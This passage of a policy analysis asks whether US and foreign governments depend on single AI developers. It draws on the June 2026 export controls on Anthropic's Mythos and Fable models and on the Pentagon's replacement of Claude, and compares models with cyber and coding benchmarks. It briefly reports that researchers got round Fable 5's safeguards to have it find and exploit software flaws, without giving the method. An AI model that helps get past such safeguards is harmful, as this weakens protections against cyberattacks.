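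A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer said the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, and described the order as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. Anthropic cut off Americans too because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Customers who used the models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud also lost access.

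The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model had identified several software flaws and shown how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that many less capable models could find the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, customers could have used one of those models for that kind of work instead. But Anthropic also said Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws more effectively than any other model, so customers who needed its full ability had no equal substitute.

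On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day, but Bove (2026) called the settlement "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

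### Why a foreign government may have only one supplier

Anthropic had not wanted to turn anyone away, but its foreign customers lost access to its models as if it had refused to serve them. The US government could issue similar orders to other American developers. The government had reportedly also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, starting with a small group of approved organisations, according to HSF Kramer.

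A foreign government therefore has to consider a decision that could remove all its American suppliers together. Suppose the agency in the invented example is outside the United States and that A, B, C and E are all American. For this risk they are one supplier with 1,080 of the 1,140 units. At a demand of 100, the RSI of that combined supplier is:

RSI = (1,140 − 1,080) / 100 = 0.6

The agency could run short after a single decision by the US government, rather than four separate refusals by suppliers. A US agency with the same five suppliers would normally still run short only after four refusals, since its own government has little reason to cut it off. But American customers lost access to Fable 5 in June because Anthropic could not separate them from foreigners.

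Some foreign leaders drew a similar conclusion. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed overreliance on certain models and said, "It is never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. Earlier that month the European Union had launched a plan to depend less on foreign technology. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission executive vice-president responsible for the plan, warned against depending on a single supplier, company or foreign country. An auditor could test for each kind of dependence by removing a different group of suppliers.

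Counting all American developers as one supplier is a worst case, and the June order was much less severe. It covered two models that had been on sale for three days, so few customers could have rebuilt their work around them. Anthropic's older models and its rivals' models remained available, and the controls lasted 18 days. An agency that could wait three weeks or go back to an older model would have lost little. A foreign government should calculate the result twice, once with American developers deciding separately and once with all of them removed, and judge how likely the second case is for each task.

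Foreign customers have few ways to contest such an order. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government over the loss of access. Anthropic disagreed with the order but negotiated instead of going to court, and HSF Kramer suggested that companies might get controls lifted faster this way. A government that buys from an American developer cannot count on the developer to resist such an order.

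The alternative is a supplier that Washington cannot switch off. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, told Axios that Chinese models, especially open-weight ones, would be an attractive back-up for some uses. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said that China was roughly six months behind the United States at the frontier. A lag of that length matters little for a task whose requirements are fixed and already met by Chinese models, but much more for one whose requirements keep rising, such as cyber defence.

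A government's protection also depends on how it obtains the Chinese model. If it buys access from a Chinese company, the Chinese government may be able to end that access, so the buyer is protected only as long as Washington and Beijing don't both cut it off. If it runs an open-weight model on its own computers, neither Washington nor Beijing can withdraw the copy it already has. RUSI noted that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. British companies including BAE Systems and Babcock plan instead to develop a "fully sovereign" frontier model.

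Both routes need computers, and Leicht said no other country was close to the United States in building data centres or producing chips. Before June 2026, US export controls on AI mostly covered chips and computing power. A foreign government can keep using the computers it already owns, but it may need American consent to buy more. It should therefore count only its installed capacity when it calculates what it could do without American developers.

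## Was Anthropic indispensable to the US military in 2026?

When Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in February 2026, no other developer's model was running on the military's classified networks, so the military could not have replaced Claude there. By early October it had done so. Anthropic was therefore pivotal over days or weeks, but not over about seven months. The case is weaker evidence of what happens when a developer suddenly refuses to serve a government, because the government ended this relationship and Anthropic had offered to keep supplying Claude until a replacement was ready.

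### The only model on classified networks

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 Anthropic also supplied Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the military used Claude for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations (Amodei 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*).

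Much of this work ran through Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines large amounts of classified data and helps military staff find targets and decide which to strike first. The military mainly used Claude to sift intelligence reports, summarise them and pick out patterns, according to a source quoted in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent, and that it was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon.

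In February 2026 Claude was the only AI model available in the military's classified systems, as Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* reported. Every other developer therefore had an R of 0, since its model was not authorised and integrated. However much classified work the military wanted done that week, the eligible supply without Anthropic was nothing:

RSI = 0 / D = 0

Anthropic was indispensable largely because it had completed the vetting for classified work before its competitors. Capability was a smaller obstacle to replacing it. A senior official told Axios that competing models were "just behind" in specialised government applications, so at least some of them might have passed the capability threshold for summarising reports. But their developers had not yet gone through the vetting, which had taken 18 months for Anthropic's clearance to support top secret projects.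 OpenAI said in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it had not sought a classified contract earlier because it did not think its safeguards were ready.

### The two uses that Anthropic refused

The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work. The Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists these facts as undisputed. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

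Amodei argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. The government could already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life. On weapons, he argued that frontier models were not yet reliable enough. In a statement reported by Fortune (2026), the Pentagon replied that it would not let a supplier restrict "the lawful use of a critical capability". An official told Axios that the two categories had large grey areas and that the military could not negotiate with Anthropic over each case.

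An auditor would have to test the two uses Anthropic refused separately from the rest of Claude's work, and it isn't clear that the military had any demand for them. The Pentagon maintained that the law already prohibited them. Amodei wrote that, as far as he knew, the two exceptions had not held back the military's use of Claude. If no one in the Pentagon wanted these uses, Anthropic was not withholding anything the military needed at the time. And if Amodei was right about reliability, no developer's model was reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, so losing Anthropic would have made no difference there either.

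Anthropic was indispensable to the Pentagon only for the work it was willing to do. The Pentagon could lose that work only if Anthropic withdrew altogether or the Pentagon itself ended the relationship.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised Anthropic's concerns. The wider market did include many other vendors, but none of them could have taken over Claude's classified work that week. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms, and Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

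On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label the US government usually reserves for businesses linked to foreign adversaries. Yet the two sides kept negotiating. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the designation, the Pentagon's lead negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

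### Claude in the war on Iran

The US military used Claude that same weekend in its attack on Iran and kept using it afterwards, according to two sources in CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*. It struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, according to a Washington Post report carried in The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026).

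Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day and could be ready for its next strike in under four hours. He said AI was doing analysis that had once taken days, though a human was still involved in the decisions.

Montgomery's figures show how much the result depends on how demand is defined. If the military needed to sort intelligence at that pace, its time horizon was a few hours and it had no substitute for Claude. If it only needed the intelligence sorted eventually, human analysts could have done some of the work, as they had before. Without Claude, the United States could still have fought, but the campaign would have been slower.

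Other users could give up Claude much sooner. The Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the first week of March. According to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, a Marine Corps colonel said on 20 March that the service would not use Claude in Maven. The military's dependence was therefore uneven, and was probably greatest among the staff running operations against Iran, who had built Claude into urgent daily work.

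### Early estimates of the time needed

On 6 March Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, ordered military leaders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. They were to prioritise systems supporting critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defence. Davies allowed exemptions only for critical national security work "where no viable alternative exists".

This condition is close to a pivotal-supplier test for a single task, so a list of the exemptions Davies granted would show where officials believed the military could not manage without Claude. No such list appears to be public. The number of requests alone would be harder to interpret. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, expected a flurry of them, partly because contractors would struggle to prove that their software contained nothing from Anthropic (Alper (2026), in *Pentagon opens door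 to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*). A contractor could have that problem even if it had a good replacement for Claude.

Early estimates of how long replacing Claude would take varied because people were describing different parts of the work. A source close to Palantir said it was simple to remove one model and install another, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* But the military also had to rebuild whatever it had connected to Claude, and any replacement needed security approval before it could run on a classified system. Kahn called software changes at the Pentagon "excruciating" and said even installing Microsoft Office took many months.

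Staff would also need time to learn a new model's weaknesses. People who had used Claude for months knew which of its answers to check. Kahn worried that they would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. A replacement can therefore pass the capability threshold in a test and still do the job worse at first.

On 17 March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran away from Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). On that estimate, the move could not start until at least seven weeks after the break. Stanley had little reason to exaggerate the delay, since the Pentagon wanted to show it could manage without Anthropic.

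### The terms other developers accepted

On the day of the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon, OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks. The contract allows use "for all lawful purposes", the principle that Anthropic had rejected, but sets several limits, including a ban on the models independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. On 2 March OpenAI announced a further clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through data bought from companies.

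OpenAI argued that these terms protected the same two red lines as Anthropic's, and more effectively. The models would run only in the cloud, not on weapons, with safeguards that OpenAI controlled and cleared OpenAI staff involved. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a message to employees, though he later apologised for the message's tone.

The contracts differ most clearly on weapons. Anthropic wanted to prohibit fully autonomous weapons whether or not they were legal. OpenAI's clause applies only where existing rules require human control, so its protection against other autonomous weapons depends on the cloud arrangement and OpenAI's own safeguards. OpenAI said that later changes in the law would not weaken its protections, because the contract refers to the rules in force when it was signed.

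OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon excluded the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), which would need a new agreement. This meant OpenAI could not substitute for all of Anthropic's work. An auditor would have had to leave OpenAI out of the eligible supply for those agencies, however good its models were.

xAI, the developer of Grok, had a similar arrangement by early March, according to Particle.news' *CENTCOM Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran Strikes Hours After Trump Ban*. But CBS News reported several days after the break that Anthropic was still the only company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems. The Pentagon had obtained its new suppliers' consent within days, but their R was still 0.

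The public terms for Google and xAI are much less detailed than OpenAI's. Before the break, all three companies had agreed to remove their safeguards for the military's unclassified systems. A senior official told Axios that all three would accept "all lawful use" for classified work too, but another source said much was undecided. On 1 May the War Department, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, announced agreements with Google, OpenAI, SpaceX (xAI's parent company), Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. It said only that they would provide AI for "lawful operational use", which doesn't show whether Google or SpaceX obtained limits like OpenAI's.

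The agreements covered networks for secret data and the most highly classified work. The Pentagon did not say when the models would be available, and some companies were still completing their contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). An auditor therefore could not yet have counted all eight companies as eligible suppliers.

The eight companies were not all independent alternatives to Anthropic. Michael described Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies rather than model companies, and Nvidia has invested in Reflection. The main developers of closed frontier models on the list were OpenAI, Google and SpaceX. If each of these three could do a given classified task and had enough capacity for it, the military would run short only if all three refused, and even then an open-weight model might fill the gap.

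Michael said on 1 May that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner" and that the Pentagon had sought both open-source and proprietary models. In September he said that relying on a single model was a mistake even apart from the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind its rivals. Having several suppliers protects the military against both a dispute with one supplier and a model that falls behind, but only if staff can switch between them.

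The refused uses may still be different, because OpenAI said that several other frontier developers generally shared its red lines. If the Pentagon did ask for mass domestic surveillance, several suppliers could refuse for the same reason, even though all of them were willing to summarise intelligence reports.

### How quickly the work moved

On 8 June, more than three months after the break, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). But the military was already using OpenAI's and SpaceX's tools before the May agreements widened their role, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026).

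Michael gave the clearest progress report on 10 September, telling reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also said all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". If so, the military had replaced Claude in its best-known classified use by about early July, a little over four months after the break.

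The BBC's sources described a slower change. The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, but several sources told it that the military had still been using Claude at the beginning of the month, including for operations against Iran, according to 吳's (2026) account of the report in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*. Claude's work had included sorting satellite images and drone footage and helping to identify possible targets, the kind of work Maven supports.

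Michael's overall figure is consistent with the BBC's report, because about a tenth of the work still had to move in September. His statement about Maven is harder to reconcile with it. Palantir may have made another model the default while some users kept Claude, or the remaining work may have run on other systems. Michael was in a good position to know, but he had a reason to describe the change as a success. The BBC's sources were anonymous, so outsiders cannot judge how much of the migration they saw. Early October is therefore a safer date than July for the end of the military's dependence.

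Both accounts fit a gradual change:

| Date in 2026 | Days since the break | Other suppliers' position in classified work | Anthropic's RSI for that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 0 | None running | 0 |
| 17 March | 18 | More than a month from the start of the move in Iran operations | About 0 |
| 1 May | 63 | Eight companies approved, some contracts unfinished | Unknown, probably below 1 |
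| 8 June | 101 | OpenAI, Google and xAI models still in testing | Unknown, probably below 1 |
| 10 September | 195 | Doing about 90% of the work, according to Michael | At least 0.9 |
| 5 October | 220 | Doing all of the remaining work | At least 1, if the military dropped no tasks |

The second column can also be read as how long the military could have waited for a replacement after 27 February. Anthropic was pivotal if the military could have waited only 18 days, but not if it could have waited 220. The evidence doesn't show the exact day the result changed.

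The September figure of 0.9 is a minimum because it counts only the work that other suppliers had taken over, not all the work they could have done. If they could already do the last 10% and officials had not yet moved it, the true RSI might have been above 1. But if only Claude could yet do the tasks in that 10%, Anthropic's RSI for those tasks was still 0. Michael also did not say what his percentage measured, and moving 90% of users could be much easier than moving 90% of the systems they used.

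Cyber operations may have been the hardest work to move to another supplier. In April the NSA reportedly began using Anthropic's cyber model, Mythos, even though the agency is part of the Pentagon. The NSA could not simply have switched to OpenAI, because OpenAI's original agreement excluded the agency. A department-wide average could therefore hide one agency's continued dependence on Anthropic.

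### Why seven months is not a technical minimum

The Pentagon could probably have replaced Claude sooner if it had issued its orders faster. Hegseth's original six months would have ended on 27 August. Davies' 180 days would have ended on 2 September, but in April she issued a nearly identical order that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September. The second order came a week after a California court blocked the original designation but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. The Air Force took until 21 May to issue its own instructions, which were less than a page long, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

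Contractors also had to work out which of their applications relied on Claude, sometimes through another company's software. The Air Force Research Laboratory asked its contractors to find and report every use by 1 August and remove them all by 1 September. Some of the seven months was therefore spent finding where Claude was used, which would have been unnecessary if the military had kept a good register of its AI suppliers.

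The systems' complexity also mattered. The Pentagon missed its original target because several systems included Claude, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a South Korean account of the BBC report. A former defence official told the BBC that such tools could not simply be plugged in and out, and removing them would be painful.

Because of these delays, the roughly seven months this replacement took is a poor estimate of how long an emergency replacement would take. If Claude had been unavailable, officials might have approved the alternatives faster and accepted more mistakes. But they would also have had no working system to rely on while testing the replacements.

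### A planned removal and a sudden refusal

Anthropic offered several times to help the Pentagon move its work to another supplier, including before their break. On 5 March it promised to provide models at nominal cost, with support from its engineers, for as long as the transition required and the government allowed (Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*). The military could therefore keep using Claude while it tested and installed the alternatives.

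Anthropic may not have been able to cut off the military's access to Claude in February. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once it was on the Pentagon's systems, although Michael had warned that the company might try to disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic could refuse to renew a contract or supply a new version, but the installed version would keep working unless the Pentagon or a contractor switched it off.

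In a test of physical supply, that installed copy counts as residual supply as long as it is good enough and someone is willing to host it, much like an open-weight model on the government's own computers. It doesn't count in a test of what Anthropic would permit, because the company could withdraw its legal consent. On 27 February the RSI could have been about 1 on the first test, but it was 0 on the second. The installed copy would have become less useful as rivals improved and the military's needs changed, so if the Pentagon had made no other arrangements, Anthropic's refusal would have done more harm after a year than after a day.

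The replacements' performance is also uncertain. Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's model and found Grok far faster than either, which suggests that rival models were good enough for at least some tasks. But Michael had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic, so it would have been awkward for him to say that the new models were worse. The Pentagon has not published error rates or comparisons of the same work before and after the change, and it could have reported that it had moved all its work even if the new service was slower or less accurate.

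The Pentagon now has more suppliers to turn to, but the new arrangements may also make a future refusal more abrupt. OpenAI runs its own safeguards for the classified models, can update them, and says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke its terms. Anthropic had no such technical control over Claude, so OpenAI could probably stop a prohibited use faster than Anthropic could have before the Pentagon removed it.

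## Is any developer indispensable for other government work?

Commentators have given opposite answers to this question. Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a think tank on European and American policy, argued that the heads of frontier AI companies control something that democratic governments need but cannot "credibly threaten to do without". Sasan Goodarzi, the chief executive of the accounting-software company Intuit, has said that language models "are commodities", meaning goods that differ little from one seller to another. The investor Mary Meeker similarly wrote in 2025 that models were converging and that any well-funded rival could quickly copy an innovation. Brookings cited both Goodarzi and Meeker in March 2026.

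By autumn 2026, the US military could probably replace any one developer for unclassified office work, and the government could probably do the same for most of its software development and science. Rostoum's claim is strongest for cyber operations, where Anthropic's restricted Mythos models led several official tests, but a rival caught up on one important test within about five weeks.

Neither claim is based on a test of whether one model could replace another. The National Security Agency (NSA) used Mythos while the Pentagon was treating Anthropic as a supply chain risk, and Rostoum inferred from this that the US government considered the model indispensable. But an agency may use the best model even when the second-best would do. Goodarzi's company sells commercial software and doesn't need a government's authorisation to change models.

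### Office work and GenAI.mil

Most office work has a low capability threshold. Staff ask a chat assistant to draft a letter or summarise a document, and they can check the result before using it. The threshold also changes little from year to year.

The Pentagon's platform for such work on unclassified networks is GenAI.mil, which it opened in December 2025 to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Since 31 August 2026 they have been able to choose among Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). All three are cleared for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest level for sensitive unclassified data. If each company has enough capacity to serve every user, users would lose the service only if all three refused to supply it.

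Google's position was much stronger before that date, because Gemini was GenAI.mil's only frontier model for almost nine months. By early July the platform had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). If Google had withdrawn, these users would have had no other frontier model on the platform, so Google's residual supply index (RSI) was 0. But many of them had presumably done the same paperwork without the platform a few months earlier. A withdrawal would have slowed their work, which is a much smaller loss than the RSI suggests.

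Adding a supplier took months even though both sides wanted it. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the plan on 9 February. In June, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) reported that the launch was weeks away. ChatGPT arrived on the platform 203 days after the announcement. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic kept Claude from ever joining.

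For some staff, missing features now matter more than the choice of model. One official told Vincent in September that they got as much done in 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home as in four hours on government systems. The official explained that GenAI.mil had no API for connecting other software, could not work inside an email inbox and did not let them build agents. The restriction on agents may not have applied to everyone, since a Pentagon team was teaching sailors to build them in July.

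The twelvefold difference is one person's estimate, and some of it may come from Claude itself. But a fourth model without these features would not help with a task that needs them. Suppose an official wants AI to sort incoming email. None of the three suppliers can do this on GenAI.mil, so eligible supply is zero and each has an RSI of 0. The test labels all three pivotal, as it did every seller during California's outright shortage, although none is withholding anything. The Pentagon could solve the problem by improving its platform.

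### Software development

Programming has a wider range of thresholds. A model may be good enough to fix a small fault but not to rewrite a large program without help. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, compared several of them in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The scores are percentages:

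| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real software | 75.3 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| FrontierScience | Solve science olympiad problems | 74.5 | 83.0 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
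| ExploitBench | Turn known software flaws into working attacks | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF Archive Diamond | Solve hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |

PortBench resembles a common government job, moving an old program into a modern language. If an agency needed a score of 70%, models from both Anthropic and OpenAI would pass, so neither company would be pivotal on its own. They would be jointly pivotal among the models in the table, because GLM-5.2 would fail. At a threshold of 35%, GLM-5.2 would pass too, and the agency could run it without either company's consent.

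The open-weight model GLM-5.2 trails Mythos Preview by about 14 points on one programming test, SWE-Bench Verified, and by about 38 on another, PortBench. SWE-Bench Verified is public, so its problems can end up in a model's training data, while CAISI keeps PortBench private. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Models may therefore seem more interchangeable on public tests than in an agency's own work.

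Open-weight models have improved since then. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two newer Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic had built its business. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that both open-weight and closed models could handle jobs that take a person less than eight hours, but that open-weight models reached the 8-to-12-hour range about four months after closed ones. This measure counts a model as able to handle a job if it succeeds half the time, which is too low a standard for work that nobody checks.

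An agency can usually wait weeks or months for a new coding tool, because its existing software keeps running. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all sell to civilian agencies, so an agency probably has time to switch between them. The main uncertainty is which coding agents each network allows.

### Scientific research

The differences between models are smaller on CAISI's science tests. Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by four points on FrontierScience, but each score has a standard error of almost three points, so chance could easily produce that gap. GPT-5.5 led on GPQA Diamond. On three sets of advanced high-school mathematics problems, every model scored at least 95%.

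These results support the commodity view when scientists want help with a calculation or an explanation, but they are much weaker evidence about original research. A laboratory looking for a new material may benefit from any improvement in a model, so there is no obvious point at which a model is good enough, and an exam that every model passes cannot show which would be most useful. Scientists can often wait months for a replacement, though a disease outbreak could shorten that to days.

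### Intelligence analysis

The military had replaced Claude by October, which suggests that other models can sort and summarise classified reports acceptably. The same may not be true for intelligence agencies with their own networks.

One obstacle there is computing capacity. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, the New York Times reported that intelligence agencies were short of Nvidia's newest chips, Grace Blackwell, which they needed to run the current models of OpenAI and other developers. Anthropic's Mythos could run on older chips, which supposedly made it the only short-term solution for the NSA's classified networks. If so, Anthropic could be pivotal there even if OpenAI's model were equally good and fully authorised, because OpenAI would have too little capacity on those networks.

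A shortage of this kind ends when new chips arrive. The White House approved $9 billion for them, but Congress still had to agree. Until then, an agency might be able to use a less demanding model. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 partly on Nvidia's H200 chips, which are a generation older than Blackwell. But GLM-5.2 is Chinese, and a US intelligence agency might be unwilling to run a Chinese model even on its own computers.

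How long analysts can wait depends on the task. They may need a list of possible targets within hours, while a study of another country's economy can wait for weeks.

### Who uses Mythos for cyber work?

Cyber work is where a government would find it hardest to replace a developer. The work requires increasingly capable models, and developers restrict access to the ones that are best at finding and exploiting flaws.

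In April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos Preview, the first of its restricted cyber models, to about 40 organisations and named only 12 of them. The NSA was among the others, according to a source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so at least one agency used Mythos even though the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. A federal judge ruled against the Pentagon in August, but Anthropic was still trying to remove the designation in September and lost (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

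Other government users are harder to identify. The NSA's British counterparts said they had access through the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models for the government. Axios reported in *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) that the White House was discussing wider federal use with Anthropic by mid-April. But Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* that agencies that wanted Mythos were still waiting for clear instructions in June.

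Accounts of the NSA's use of Claude Mythos differ. Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, described a report that the agency was using the model for attacks and that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. A US official later said that Warner had misunderstood and that the agency had been testing the security of its internal networks. None of these accounts compares Mythos with another model, so they don't show that the NSA needed it.

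The US order of June 2026 briefly tested the NSA's dependence on Mythos. On 19 June some NSA analysts learned that they would lose the newer Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The agency's red teams, which attack its systems to find weaknesses, reportedly lost access too. A source said the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions. Some US organisations regained Mythos 5 a week later, so the interruption may have been too short to show how a lasting loss would affect the agency.

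Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that private customers were frustrated as well. Their frustration shows that they valued the suspended models, but they may still have been able to manage with the next best ones.

### How soon did rivals catch up on cyber tests?

AISI's test The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, launched in April, was the first model to complete it. By 5 May AISI had published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks. Anthropic therefore had this ability to itself for at most five weeks.

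An improved version of Mythos Preview soon moved ahead again. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, against three for GPT-5.5. It was also the first model to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In May, an agency that needed only occasional success on The Last Ones could have used either company's model, but only Anthropic's had completed Cooling Tower among the models AISI had tested.

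*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that four closed models had completed The Last Ones by August. The open-weight Kimi K3 had also completed it, but in only one of ten attempts. A model with that success rate may still be useful to an attacker who can keep trying, but it would be a poor choice for an operation in which a failed attempt could alert the target.

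Kimi K3 was much weaker at writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of a software flaw. The most serious kind lets an attacker run any code on the target computer. The strongest models produced such an exploit for 20 of 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 produced none. Kimi K3 would therefore fail the capability threshold for an agency that needs these exploits, however many copies the agency ran.

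CAISI's July scores also show that whether a developer is pivotal can depend on which test an agency chooses. If the agency had required 50% on ExploitBench, Mythos Preview would have been the only one of the four models in the table to pass. If it had required 60% on the hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 would have passed too, with a higher score than Mythos Preview. So in July, three months after Mythos Preview's launch, Anthropic may have been pivotal for writing exploits but not for other cyber work.

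These tests may overstate how easily a government could replace Anthropic. CAISI tested the American models' capabilities without the outer safeguards that developers put on the public versions. An agency would need the developer's permission to use a similar version, and the public GPT-5.5 might refuse part of the work. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 did not refuse to develop exploits, so a government running them would depend less on a developer's rules, but it would have a weaker model. The simulated networks were also easier targets than many real ones because nobody was defending them.

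### The tasks compared

Government agencies rarely publish thresholds or deadlines for their AI work, so the ones below are estimates:

| Task | Likely capability threshold | Documented authorised suppliers | Nearest open-weight substitute | Plausible time horizon | Is one developer pivotal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | Low and stable | Google, OpenAI and xAI on GenAI.mil | Many models | Days to weeks | Probably not |
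| Software development | Moderate for routine work, high for long projects | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sell to civilian agencies; coding agents on each network unknown | GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 for many tasks | Weeks to months | Probably not |
| Scientific research | Moderate for routine help, no clear limit for discovery | Unknown | GLM-5.2 or newer for routine help | Usually months | Probably not for routine help, unknown for discovery |
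| Intelligence analysis | Moderate | At least OpenAI and xAI for the military; unknown for most intelligence agencies | Unknown on classified material | Hours to weeks | Not for the military by October 2026; possibly at the NSA |
| Cyber defence | Rises as attackers improve | Anthropic at the NSA; others unknown | GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 for easier work | Hours to weeks | Possibly, for short periods |
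| Cyber offence | High and rising | Anthropic at the NSA, reportedly; others unknown | None known for the hardest exploits | Unknown | Possibly, for the hardest work |

Several developers have models good enough for most of these tasks. The greatest uncertainty is authorisation, because public information seldom shows which of these models an agency could start using immediately.

### On how many days is one developer alone?

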